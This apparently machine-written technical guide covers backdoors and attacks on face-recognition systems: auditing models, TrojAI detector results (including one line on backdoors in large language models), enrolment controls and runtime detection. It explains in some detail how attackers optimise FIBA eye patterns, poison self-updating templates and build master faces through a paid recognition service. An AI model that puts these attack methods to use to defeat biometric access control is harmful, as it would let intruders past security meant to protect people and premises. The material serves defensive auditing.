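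The auditor can compare networks instead of classes by training, say, ten clean liveness checks of the same design as the suspect. For each network, the auditor measures the smallest pattern that changes the result from spoof to live, the only change that matters for security. If the clean networks need patterns of 50 to 70 pixels and the suspect needs 12, the suspect deserves a closer look. The auditor should train the clean networks on data comparable to the supplier's, because otherwise a difference in trigger size may come from the training data rather than a backdoor.

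TrojAI had no liveness round. Its malware rounds are the nearest equivalent, since a malware detector also has to separate harmless inputs from harmful ones. Backdoor detection using weight statistics reached an AUC of 0.99 in two of these rounds and 0.72 in a third. However, some of the malware networks had only a few small layers, and a backdoor can be harder to detect in a liveness check that works on images.

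### A face detector outputs boxes and landmarks

An object detector considers many candidate boxes in every image, and a trigger could affect any of them. Searching every combination of box and class with the older scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, which a TrojAI team developed for object detectors, cuts the search down in three phases:

1. It uses a few clean images to pick the pairs of classes most likely to be involved, such as cats that the detector might report as dogs.
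2. It places a trial patch near objects of the first class and adjusts it to make the boxes change to the second class. After a few steps it drops the boxes that hardly respond and concentrates on the rest. It also restricts the patch to polygons, because a physical trigger for a detector is likely to be a compact object.
3. It checks how often the finished patch works and how confident the detector is in the wrong answer.

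ODSCAN finishes in a few hundred seconds. On 594 models, 290 of them backdoored, its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for six scanners adapted from image classification. The third phase is difficult because some patches fool a clean detector more than half the time, and the search's reconstruction of a real trigger may work only 50% to 70% of the time.

The test needs further changes for face detectors. A Face Generation Attack makes the detector report a face where there is none, so the auditor would search for a patch that makes the detector report a face when placed on empty backgrounds. The search may produce a patch that looks like a face, which a detector without a backdoor should also report. Someone therefore has to look at the patch, and a square of noise that the detector confidently reports as a face would be suspicious.

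A Landmark Shift Attack does not change any class, so the auditor could instead search for the smallest patch that rotates the landmarks by a similar angle on many faces without moving the boxes. ODSCAN was not designed for this search, so an auditor who writes one should first test it on a detector with a planted landmark backdoor.

### How well detectors did in TrojAI

TrojAI's main strength is that the people who built the detectors could not see the models used to grade them. Over the programme, the test teams produced 19,264 models for 27 sets, and about half of the models had backdoors. They published part of each set for training and kept the rest on a server at NIST, the US standards agency. Competing teams submitted their detectors as sealed programs, which NIST ran without a network connection. Teams could submit about twice a day and gradually tune a detector to the hidden models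 by watching its score, so NIST kept another set of models in reserve to check for this.

These were the best results for trigger inversion in the image rounds:

| Task and date | Models in the hidden test set | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
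| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |

Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models got larger. None of the rounds tested face recognition. The early rounds used traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, with coloured polygons or photographic filters as triggers.

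Detectors will probably do worse for a buyer than these figures, because many had adapted to the round they were built for. The test teams ran detectors from the second, third and fourth image-classification rounds on models from the other two rounds. One team's entry did well on the third round, for which it was written, but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's entries generalised better with each round. But many detectors remained very sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the suspect model, which a buyer may not know.

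Combining detectors helped. Combinations from several teams did better than those from a single team, probably because different methods make different mistakes. The gain was less reliable on the models held in reserve. This gives a buyer reason to run a weight analysis and a trigger inversion rather than two similar versions of either.

False alarms were a problem throughout, and some came from "natural" trojans in clean models. Ex-Ray, another TrojAI method, tries to distinguish these from planted backdoors by checking whether a pattern contains only the normal differences between two classes. In the paper's example, two men, Alex and Brian, differ only in their noses. The network is working as it should if it identifies Alex as Brian when the pattern gives him Brian's nose, but not if a green square has the same effect. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17% to 41%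 and of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

A buyer should reject or repair a model that has a trojan, whether natural or planted, because an intruder can use either kind. But the buyer should not accuse the supplier on that evidence alone.

Half of the TrojAI models had backdoors, but backdoors are presumably much rarer in real products. Suppose 1% of models on the market have backdoors, and a detector catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of clean models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 9 with backdoors and 99 clean ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct. Of the 892 models that passed, one would have a backdoor, so a pass would usefully lower the buyer's estimate of the risk from 1% to about 0.1%. An alarm should lead to further tests before anyone concludes that the model has a backdoor.

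An attacker can also settle for a backdoor that works only some of the time. In question-answering models, such backdoors typically lowered the AUC of TrojAI's detectors by less than 0.05. In a later round with large language models, four detectors had perfect scores on reliable backdoors, but the worst of the four did no better than guessing on less reliable ones. There was no equivalent test on images, though one would be valuable because an intruder may only need a physical trigger that works one time in five to get through a door.

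The final report recommends that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test models before using them in critical systems. It also advises filtering inputs and monitoring models during operation, because no single safeguard is enough. The results support this advice. In most image rounds, even the best detectors missed some backdoors, even though the models were much like those the detectors' builders had practised on.

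### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even better scanners will not detect every backdoor. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. They gave two constructions, which hide the backdoor from different kinds of auditor.

The first backdoor evades an auditor who can only feed in images and see the results. The attacker adds a hidden check to the model. If part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. Producing a valid signature requires the attacker's private key, so an auditor is very unlikely to find a working input by trial and error. The method works on any kind of model, but an auditor who can inspect the network might notice the part that checks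 signatures. Camera noise would probably also change the exact values that a signature needs, so this backdoor is better suited to an attacker who can inject digital images than to one who wears glasses as a trigger in front of a camera.

The second construction stays hidden even from an auditor with full access to the weights and the training data. It works for a simple kind of model in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker draws the random numbers from a subtly altered distribution. Distinguishing this distribution from the unaltered one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

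Both results assume an attacker who controls the training, such as a dishonest contractor. The second has been proved only for simple networks, not for the deep ones used in face recognition, and neither covers the cruder backdoors that data poisoning usually produces. The theorems rule out a universal test, but an auditor can still catch many of the backdoors that attackers know how to make.

Help Net Security reported in 2026 that a backdoor can lie dormant until a customer adapts the model to a new task. This is a more practical way to evade an audit, and it means the buyer has to repeat the audit after any fine-tuning.

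### An audit sequence

No standard procedure exists for face recognition. The following order puts the cheap checks first and uses each method where it fits best:

1. Check the signature and record the hash of the exact file under test. Compare the network's structure with the published design it claims to follow, and ask the supplier to justify any unexplained component. This takes little time and can expose a backdoor built into the structure itself.
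2. Collect what the tests need: a few hundred clean face images, the starting model if the supplier fine-tuned one, the temporary classification layer if it still exists, and several clean models of the same design for comparison.
3. Plant backdoors in copies of a clean model, using a patch, an accessory and a diffuse pattern. These copies show which kinds of trigger the audit can find.
4. Run a weight analysis if there are enough reference models. Treat a high score as a reason to search harder.
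5. Run a trigger inversion suited to each network. Search for strangers with similar embeddings on the extractor, for spoofs that pass as live on the liveness check, and for false faces and shifted landmarks on the detector.
6. Paste a catalogue of accessories onto faces and measure how often strangers match. Include combinations of two if time allows.
7. Try any suspicious pattern on new images and on the clean models. If it works only on the suspect model, print it or find a matching object and test it in front of the camera.
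8. Repeat the audit after every update, fine-tuning or change of supplier.

The third step is easy to skip and probably the most informative. An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have found a backdoor had there been one. The number of planted backdoors also matters. If ten are planted and the audit finds them all, its true catch rate for backdoors of that kind could still be as low as 74%, because an audit with that rate would find all ten about 5% of the time.

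A buyer without the staff to run this audit can hire a laboratory, but should ask for its results on the planted backdoors as well as its verdict on the model. If the audit finds a working trigger, the buyer should stop using the model while deciding whether to repair or replace it.

### How to word the result

"No backdoor found" describes what happened in the audit. "No backdoor" is a claim about the model, and none of these tests can establish it. The difference is easy to lose when a long technical report becomes one line in a purchasing file, so the auditor should write that line. It should name the file, the kinds of trigger covered, the catch rate on planted backdoors and the main gaps. For example:

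> We tested version 4.2 of the feature extractor for backdoors triggered by patches covering up to 5% of the face or by any of 50 common accessories, and found none. When we planted 20 such backdoors in copies of a clean model, the same tests found 18. We did not test for faint patterns covering the whole face, and this result does not apply to the model after further training.

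## Controlling enrolment and the stored templates

Even a careful audit leaves some kinds of trigger untested. Enrolment gives the operator another chance to stop an All-to-One attack, because the backdoor is no use to an intruder until an accomplice has enrolled wearing the trigger. Enrolment can take place in an office, in good light, with a member of staff watching, so it is easier to control than a doorway, where the camera has to cope with hats, shadows and people in a hurry.

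### The two steps of an All-to-One attack

In the attack Le Roux and colleagues describe, the accomplice is someone with the right to enrol, such as an employee or a student.

1. The accomplice enrols wearing the trigger. The backdoored extractor produces an embedding in the region that it reserves for trigger-wearers, and the system stores this as the accomplice's template.
2. An intruder puts on the same trigger and goes up to the camera. The new embedding falls in the same region, so the system admits the intruder as the accomplice. Any number of people can repeat this step.

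The operator can interrupt the first step in several ways, though the case for them rests more on reasoning than on tests:

| Measure | How it interrupts the attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised capture | Staff notice the trigger, or the accomplice doesn't dare to wear it | None |
| No accessories | The accomplice has to take the trigger off | None for checks by staff; an automatic quality check passed most triggers |
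| Images from different days | The trigger has to work every time, in changing light | Indirect, from one sticky-note trigger |
| Comparison with an identity document | The template should not match the accomplice's passport photo | Tests on blended photographs, none on triggers |

Enrolment is rarely supervised. *UniID* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 84.6% of users had enrolled without supervision. Some systems also let people replace their photo later through an app, so supervising only the first enrolment gives almost no protection. The same rules should apply to every replacement and to re-enrolment after a change of model.

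Live capture on the operator's own camera is safer than an uploaded photo, which can be altered in ways a reviewer would not notice. Amada, Liew and colleagues (2021) changed the pixels of a face image so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a face verification system then matched the altered image to several different people. Live capture also makes a faint wave pattern over the whole face much harder to use, since the accomplice would have to wear it.

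A rule against accessories covers glasses, stickers and hand-held objects, but not a trigger made of make-up. Software is a poor substitute for a person when checking for triggers. The face quality check that Le Roux and colleagues added to their system passed 90.3% of faces with a noise patch, 79.1% with a patterned mask and 70.2% with a wave. Such checks estimate how well a face will work for recognition, and a small patch in one corner hardly affects that.

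Taking enrolment images on several days may help because the sticky-note trigger worked much less often across days than within a single day. If a trigger fails on the second day, the extractor responds to the accomplice's real face and the two images probably won't match, but a reliable trigger would still pass. Taking one of the images without warning, some days after enrolment, is more useful because an accomplice who isn't wearing the trigger should then fail to match their own template.

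Comparing a new employee with their passport photo works in the same way, as long as the operator uses the deployed extractor. If an employee looks just like their photo but their template doesn't match it, the enrolment is worth investigating. Some honest employees will also fail this comparison. In the full system that Le Roux and colleagues tested, a clean MobileFaceNet failed to match 3.7% of pairs of images of the same person. At that rate, staff would have to check 37 of every 1,000 enrolments by hand, and probably more if the photos are old.

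The closest tests concern morphs, photographs that blend two faces so that both people match the same document. In *Face Re-morphing*, Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki (2026) blend the document photo with a trusted live image and measure how much this raises its similarity to the live image. The similarity should barely change if both pictures show the same person, but it should rise if the document photo is a morph, say from 0.55 to 0.75 (invented figures). One of their test conditions represents an accomplice applying for the document. They report favourable results on one set of morphs, but a trigger is not a second person's face, so the method may not detect one. Morphs also show that the document itself may be false.

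### FIBA, an attack on a system without a backdoor

FIBA needs no access to the model or its training data. In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) first covered parts of the face in 1,000 pairs of photographs of different people. Covering the eyes or nose made the two people's embeddings much more alike, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. They concluded that extractors tell people apart by a small part of the face.

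FIBA covers the eye region with a printed pattern. This hides much of what distinguishes the wearers and gives them all the same new features. A program adjusts the pattern *p* to raise

$$S(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\cos\bigl(f(x_i\oplus p),\,f(v\oplus p)\bigr)$$

where *f* is the extractor, *v* is a photograph of the accomplice, the *x<sub>i</sub>* are photographs of *n* strangers, and ⊕ means pasting the pattern onto the face. Further terms make the pattern easier to print and harder to detect. The program needs no photographs of the eventual intruders. For commercial systems, whose extractors they could not see, the researchers optimised the pattern on five public extractors at once.

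An auditor looking for an All-to-One backdoor runs much the same search, so the audit can find a pattern like this one even when the extractor is clean.

In digital tests, the researchers designed patterns on one extractor and tried them on five others. With good photographs to work from, people wearing the pattern matched the accomplice 92% to almost 100% of the time, compared with under 1% for people without it. With poorer photographs the rate fell as low as 52%. They then tried five commercial services, first with digital images and then with volunteers wearing printed patterns:

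| Service | Digital images | Printed pattern at enrolment and at the camera |
|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 24 of 25 |
| Face++ | 100% | 24 of 25 |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 14 of 25 |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 8 of 25 |
| Huawei | 18.6% | 2 of 25 |

The paper also reports attacks on three access-control devices with built-in liveness checks. Volunteers got through 25, 13 and 5 times out of 25, with up to three chances to adjust the pattern. (The paper prints 42% beside the 13, but 13 of 25 is 52%.) When they also wore an ordinary face mask, they got through all three devices every time, because almost none of their own faces was visible. Asking people to take off face masks is therefore an easy precaution.

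Each set of 25 physical samples comes from five patterns and five wearers, too few to show much about how results vary between people. The researchers report success above 95% on one service under different lighting, but they simulated the lighting by changing the brightness of photographs in software, which is an easier test than coming back on another day. In the full system that Le Roux and colleagues built, the liveness check stopped three in four faces wearing a FIBA pattern, but it also rejected most ordinary live faces.

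Chen, Shen and colleagues tried without success to repair an extractor by fine-tuning it to separate faces that shared a common disturbance. The similarity between people wearing the pattern fell at first, but then accuracy on ordinary faces collapsed and the similarity rose again. An auditor could correctly report that nobody had planted a backdoor in such a model, and the system would still admit anyone wearing the pattern. Enrolment control covers this case because staff are unlikely to miss a printed patch across the eyes.

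The attack in *UniID* makes controlling enrolment even more important. An accomplice wears a patch only while enrolling, and the patch turns the stored template into an average of several intruders' faces. Those intruders can then enter without any disguise, so a camera at the door has nothing to detect. The attack requires photographs of the intruders, and according to Chen, Shen and colleagues, its success rate falls almost to zero with ten intruders.

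### Attacks without an accomplice

An intruder with no accomplice has to match someone who enrolled normally. With an ordinary extractor, geometry makes it hard for one trigger to match everybody. Suppose the templates *t<sub>i</sub>* are at right angles to each other, as those of unrelated people roughly are, and that every vector has length 1. For any embedding *e*,

$$\sum_i (e\cdot t_i)^2 \le 1$$

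If the stored templates are at right angles to one another, and a unit-length face embedding *e* matches *k* of them with a similarity of at least δ, then *k*δ² can't exceed 1, so *k* is at most 1/δ². With a threshold of 0.5, one face can match at most four people, and with 0.35 at most eight. Real templates are not exactly at right angles, and some parts of the embedding space are crowded, so the true number can be higher, but it will still be a small part of a large database.

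This fits the failed attempts by Le Roux and colleagues to plant backdoors that match many normally enrolled people. They tried shuffling labels, and also changing the training loss to pull people wearing the trigger towards everyone else. Neither method achieved a rate above 15.2%, and the highest rates came from extractors that had trained badly.

The limit doesn't apply to a network that takes two photographs together as input and classifies them as the same person or different people. Such a network can learn to output a match whenever the trigger appears, and *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) describes a backdoor of this kind. Most current systems compare embeddings instead, but a buyer should ask which method a system uses.

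An intruder can also try to impersonate a particular person. As a comparison for FIBA, Chen, Shen and colleagues designed patches to match someone who had enrolled without a patch. These worked 82% to 97% of the time on the extractor used to design them, and 0.2% to 85% of the time on other extractors. Such patches are adversarial examples, and supervised enrolment does not stop them.

Master faces are artificial faces that match unusually many people. An attacker can use them without a backdoor or an accomplice. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues suggested in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) that master faces come from dense areas of the embedding space. Later studies found them no better than random faces against modern extractors, so the attack no longer seemed viable.

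In August 2026, Paik, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net!*, revived it. Many face recognition products run on a commercial service that anyone can buy. The attacker pays for the same service and collects similarity scores between photographs of other people. Enough scores reveal how the embeddings lie relative to one another. The attacker then picks a few points that together are close to as many embeddings as possible, and generates a face for each point. Against Amazon's service, collecting the scores cost about $100. These were the chances of matching one enrolled person, on photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild:

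| False acceptance rate per comparison | Random faces, 5 tries | Master faces, 5 tries | Random faces, 30 tries | Master faces, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.493% | 1.365% | 2.920% | 5.218% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.049% | 0.143% | 0.294% | 0.817% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.007% | 0.046% | 0.041% | 0.114% |

The study's largest gain, against an open-source extractor, was 9.5-fold, but only from 0.008% to 0.076%. Results at the strictest threshold are also based on very few matches. On the study's other test set, of 10,572 people, the same attack reached 0.040%, or about four people.

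For 1:1 matching with a strict threshold and few tries, the study changes little. Searching a gallery is another matter, because the intruder only has to match somebody. If ρ is the chance of matching one person, the chance of matching at least one of *N* is

$$1-(1-\rho)^N$$

assuming the templates are independent. Take 1,000 enrolled people, five tries and a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000. Random faces get in 39% of the time and master faces 76%. To keep the master-face figure below 1% at that threshold, the operator could enrol only seven people.

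A large gallery therefore needs a much stricter threshold, or a card or PIN that turns the search into a 1:1 check. Limiting the number of tries also helps. Paik and colleagues suggest services add random noise to their scores, but they did not test this. Their attack was entirely digital, so it is unknown how often a master face would pass a liveness check.

### Systems that update their own templates

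Because faces change, some systems update the stored template by blending in each accepted image. An intruder can exploit these updates to alter a template after a properly supervised enrolment.

In a two-dimensional example, embeddings are directions on a dial, and the system accepts any face within 60 degrees of the stored template (a cosine similarity of at least 0.5). The legitimate user and the template start at 0 degrees and the intruder is at 90, so the system refuses the intruder. The intruder then presents an altered face at 50 degrees. The system accepts it and moves the template halfway, to 25. A second altered face, at 75 degrees, is again 50 degrees from the template, so the system accepts it and moves the template to 50. The intruder's own face is now only 40 degrees away and gets in undisguised. The legitimate user is 50 degrees away on the other side, so still gets in and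 notices nothing.

In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) carried out this attack on face recognition networks. They succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten altered images when they knew the network, and in about 15% when they had to work from a substitute network.

Their detection method compares the direction of each template update with that of earlier ones and flags a consistent drift. Changes of light, expression or glasses tend to push a template in different directions, whereas an intruder has to keep pushing it towards the same place. The researchers tested the method against harmless changes that also push steadily one way. Its equal error rate was 7% to 14%, and it detected over 99% of attacks after two altered images.

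An error rate near 10% is tolerable here if a flag only cancels the update, though it would be too high at a door. With 2,000 users and one genuine update each per month, the system would skip about 200 updates a month, and most of those users would still get in with their old template.

A simpler safeguard is to keep the original template and limit how far the current one may drift from it. In the example, a limit of 25 degrees would block the second update and leave the intruder 65 degrees away. People whose faces change a lot would have to enrol again in person. An operator with few users can switch off automatic updates instead.

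Automatic updates may also help an accomplice. Someone who enrolled honestly could wear a faint version of a trigger, then stronger ones, until the template moved into the backdoor's region. Nobody seems to have tested this attack, but the drift limit should make it harder.

### Searching the stored templates

If several accomplices enrol with the same trigger, their templates will be nearly the same, and the operator can look for such templates without knowing the trigger. This check is a suggestion with no measured success rate, since Le Roux and colleagues leave the detection of poisoned embeddings to future work.

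The program compares every template with every other and lists the pairs above the match threshold. Here are the similarities for five people, with a threshold of 0.5:

| | Ben | Carla | Dev | Emma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Ben | | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Carla | | | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Dev | | | | 0.04 |

Ben and Dev, who are brothers, score just above the threshold. Asha, Carla and Emma are unrelated, yet the system can't tell any of them apart.

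Matching pairs alone produce too many false alarms. A database of 1,000 people has 499,500 pairs, so with a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000, about 50 innocent pairs will match. With 10,000 people, about 5,000 will. Larger databases also contain closer lookalikes, as the studies reviewed in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) found.

Groups of three or more are much stronger evidence. If matches were independent, we would expect about 0.0002 innocent trios among 1,000 people (166 million possible trios times one in a trillion). Relatives and crowded areas of the embedding space will raise that number, but there should still be few enough trios to check by hand. Raising the search threshold to about 0.7 would remove more innocent matches, and people wearing FIBA patterns mostly still matched at that level.

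Staff can settle a suspicious case by calling the people in and photographing them without accessories. If the new templates still match, the people are real lookalikes, or one person enrolled under several names. If the new templates are far apart, something in the original images made the old templates alike. The original photographs would show what it was, but keeping them creates a privacy risk.

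The search misses a lone accomplice, though one is enough for the attack to work. To find that person, the operator needs a candidate trigger, for example from an audit. The operator pastes the trigger onto photographs of 100 strangers, runs the edited photographs through the deployed extractor and compares the results with every stored template. A template that matches most of the 100 very probably belongs to someone who enrolled wearing the trigger.

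## Checking images while the system is running

Checking incoming images can catch a trigger that nobody thought to test for, because an intruder has to show the real trigger to the camera. Auditors have to guess what the trigger looks like, as do operators who search the stored templates for an accomplice. But a check on incoming images has to judge each face in a second or so, and every false alarm delays an innocent person.

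### Comparing two extractors

A backdoor makes an extractor give the wrong embedding for a face, but a second extractor without that backdoor should still give the right one. In *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) therefore process the same image with two extractors and treat low agreement between them as a sign of a trigger.

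The operator can't compare the two embeddings directly, because each network arranges faces in its own way. But earlier research found that a linear transformation can convert one face network's embeddings into a good approximation of another's. A single layer is therefore enough to translate between them:

1. Obtain two extractors independently. Call one the reference and the other the probe. Either can take either role.
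2. Run both on about 13,000 face photographs, which need no names or labels. The researchers used part of FFHQ, a public collection of some 70,000 portraits that neither of their extractors had trained on.
3. Fit the translator so that the probe's translated embedding points in the same direction as the reference's embedding of the same photograph. This takes seconds on an ordinary graphics card.
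4. Run the pair on more ordinary photographs and record the scores. Choose a threshold that a small share of them, say 1%, fall below.
5. In operation, score every incoming image and flag those below the threshold.

The score is

$$s=\frac{(Wp+c)\cdot r}{\lVert Wp+c\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

where *p* is the probe's embedding, *r* is the reference's embedding, and *W* and *c* are the translator's weights. If both embeddings have 512 numbers, *W* is a table of 512 by 512. The score is the same cosine similarity that the system uses for matching, but here both embeddings come from one image.

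For example, suppose embeddings have two numbers, the threshold is 0.5, and the translator turns (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). For an ordinary visitor, the probe gives (4, −3), which the translator turns into (3, 4), and the reference gives (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96, and the image passes. The visitor puts on a trigger that affects only the probe. The probe now gives another person's embedding, (−3, −4), which the translator turns into (4, −3), while the reference still gives (4, 3). The dot product falls to 16 − 9 = 7 and the score to 0.28, so the system flags the image.

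If the pair agrees, the system can match with the better extractor's embedding or with an average of the two. If the pair disagrees, the researchers suggest archiving the image and quarantining the pair. The archived image probably contains the trigger, and the two embeddings point to the two identities involved but don't reveal which network has the backdoor.

### How often the pair caught a trigger

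The researchers paired FaceNet, which they trained themselves, with a ready-made extractor from the InsightFace library. They planted One-to-One backdoors in copies of FaceNet, so that one chosen person wearing the trigger matched one chosen victim. They used two triggers, a large checkerboard on the cheek and a small white square around a black pixel in the middle of the face. They kept the 23 large-trigger and six small-trigger networks in which the backdoor and ordinary recognition both worked at least 80% of the time.

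The table gives the share of triggered images that the pair missed, which the paper calls the false match rate. Each column is for a threshold that flags a different share of ordinary images (the false non-match rate).

| Reference and probe | Large, 0.1% | Large, 1% | Large, 5% | Small, 0.1% | Small, 1% | Small, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two FaceNets, both backdoored | 76.5% | 31.2% | 2.0% | 42.9% | 12.2% | 3.6% |
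| Two FaceNets, reference backdoored | 14.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 47.4% | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| Two FaceNets, probe backdoored | 43.3% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
| Backdoored FaceNet, InsightFace | 75.6% | 36.6% | 1.9% | 80.0% | 33.2% | 4.9% |
| InsightFace, backdoored FaceNet | 91.3% | 49.3% | 12.8% | 77.2% | 32.4% | 6.6% |

At the 1% setting, the pairs missed 22% of triggered images on average, but pairs that combined different designs missed a third to a half. Two FaceNets trained on the same data probably agree more closely on ordinary faces, which allows a higher threshold. But networks trained on the same data are also the most likely to share a backdoor.

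The trigger should not affect a pair of networks without a backdoor. At the 0.1% setting, clean pairs flagged none of the triggered images. At the 1% setting, they flagged 2.0% or 4.2% of images with the large trigger, depending on which network was the reference, and 0% or 1.7% of images with the small trigger. At the 5% setting, they flagged 26.9% or 31.1% of images with the large trigger and 13.3% or 29.2% of images with the small one.

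Those last figures are far above 5%. A checkerboard on the cheek makes any face harder to recognise, and the images came from CASIA-WebFace, while the threshold was set on portraits from a different dataset. Some of the catches in the 5% columns would therefore have happened without any backdoor. An operator should set the threshold on images from its own cameras, because one set on studio-quality portraits could produce several times the expected number of false alarms.

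### Whether one extractor has to be clean

Le Roux and colleagues object that model pairing needs at least one network known to be benign, which a buyer can rarely guarantee. Unnervik and colleagues say it does not, and the first row of the table supports them. When both FaceNets had backdoors, the pair still detected 69% of large-trigger images and 88% of small-trigger images at the 1% setting.

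The experiments support the weaker condition that the two networks must not have the same backdoor. In the worked example, a reference with the same backdoor would also output the victim's embedding, (4, −3), so the score would be a perfect 1 and the image would pass. Knowing that one network is clean still helps after an alarm, because the operator can conclude that the other is at fault.

This condition can easily fail, even when two companies train their extractors separately. If both use the same poisoned copy of MS1MV2, both extractors would learn to map the trigger to the same target identity. The inventory should show whether the two extractors share any training data or starting weights.

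Le Roux and colleagues suppose that model pairing would also work against All-to-One backdoors, but they did not test it. The reasoning is sound if only one extractor is backdoored, since the other would still respond to the wearer's own face. The check could also run at enrolment, because the accomplice has to wear the trigger then too, and a false alarm at that stage would only mean taking another photograph.

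Comparing two extractors can fail in more ways in a full pipeline. Both extractors receive their image from the same face detector, so a backdoored detector would give both the same misaligned face. Nobody has measured whether they would then disagree. A FIBA pattern could also fool both extractors, because it works on clean extractors and its designers can optimise it on several at once. The published tests used digital patterns pasted onto faces, not physical objects in front of a camera.

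### STRIP and blended images

STRIP is an older check that needs only one network. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), who introduced it, reasoned that a good trigger works on any image, so it should keep working when someone blends the image with another. The program blends the incoming image with *N* others, gives the blends to a classifier, and calculates the average entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

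Here *y<sub>n,i</sub>* is the probability that the classifier gives to class *i* for blend *n*. Entropy measures uncertainty. If a classifier can recognize four people and gives each a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one person's probability to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the entropy is 0.24 bits. STRIP flags images with unusually low entropy.

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on handwritten digits, small pictures of objects, and traffic signs. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary images, STRIP missed no triggers in four of five set-ups and 1.85% in the fifth. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough and added about 6 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction. The researchers warn that STRIP may miss a trigger that works only on certain classes. One-to-One backdoors in face networks are of this kind, because they work only when a particular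 person wears the trigger.

STRIP did not do as well on faces. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, it was one of the four defences that failed to perform as expected against physical triggers, even though the networks were closed-set classifiers, the kind it was designed for.

An extractor has no class probabilities, so the formula doesn't apply to it. An operator could measure the similarity between the blends' embeddings, but this signal is weaker for faces because a blend of two faces tends to resemble both people. This is why a morphed passport photograph can match two people. Suppose the embedding of a blend lies halfway between those of two unrelated people. Two blends of the same visitor with different strangers would then have a similarity of 0.5, which is enough for a match in many systems, even without a trigger. Blends with a trigger should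 score higher, but only if the trigger still works at half strength. Unnervik and colleagues list STRIP among the methods that had not been evaluated on open-set recognition.

### Triggers that look natural

A filter can reject faces marked with a checkerboard without turning away legitimate users, but rejecting make-up would turn away those who normally wear it. *MakeupAttack* uses a neural network to copy a make-up style from a reference photograph onto the faces in the training data. The attack worked 96.0% of the time on average on a set of 62 public figures and 99.8% on a set of 270 people. Accuracy on ordinary faces barely changed.

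STRIP could not separate the altered images from ordinary ones at any threshold. The attackers had made this harder by using several make-up styles in the poisoned training images, chosen to suit each face, so the images did not form one obvious group. They used only the most common style at the camera.

Even a perfect make-up detector would not solve the problem, because many legitimate users wear make-up and the system would turn them away. The same goes for ordinary glasses and hats. Unnervik and colleagues also list moustaches, eyebrows, facial expressions and projected light as possible triggers, and point out that there is no reason for a liveness check to flag most of them.

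The networks in these experiments were closed-set classifiers. The make-up was digital, so the results don't show how reliably a person could reproduce the style with real cosmetics. But they are good evidence that looking for odd patches is not enough. Model pairing has an advantage, at least in principle, because it checks for a wrong embedding rather than an odd appearance.

### Asking vision-language models

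A vision-language model gives written answers to questions about an image, so it can look for oddities that nobody has listed in advance. *From Detection to Correction* describes TrueBiometric, a system that uses five such models. The paper assumes that the attacker can alter training images but leaves their labels correct, and that the defender has no verified clean dataset and doesn't know the trigger.

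Each model receives the same prompt, which asks for stickers, unnatural cosmetics, strange textures, and hats or glasses that look digitally inserted. The system flags an image if at least three of the five report something suspicious. The researchers tried this on 100 images from each of three datasets, one of which contains no faces:

| Dataset | Poisoned images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
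|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 10 of 10 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 17 of 17 | 1 of 83 (1.2%) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 of 10 | 2 of 90 (2.2%) |

Catching all 27 poisoned faces is encouraging, but a system with a true catch rate of 90% would still catch all 27 about 6% of the time. Voting did not always help. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on either face dataset, so on PubFig it did better alone than the five models did together. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 48% of the clean PubFig images and missed all ten poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Current models are much stronger and may well make fewer mistakes.

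The make-up trigger in these tests was a simple overlay blended onto parts of the face, which is easier to spot than make-up applied by a purpose-built network. Real glasses would not look digitally inserted, so the prompt as written might not detect them.

The second half of the system is meant to neutralise the trigger. It changes the flagged image in 200 small steps until a classifier gives the correct label, and the paper reports that this worked on every poisoned image. But it requires the correct label and a classifier trained only on clean data. A face recognition system at a door doesn't have the correct label, because it hasn't yet identified the visitor. Using the identity that the visitor claims would be dangerous, because the program would adjust an impostor's face until it matched the victim.

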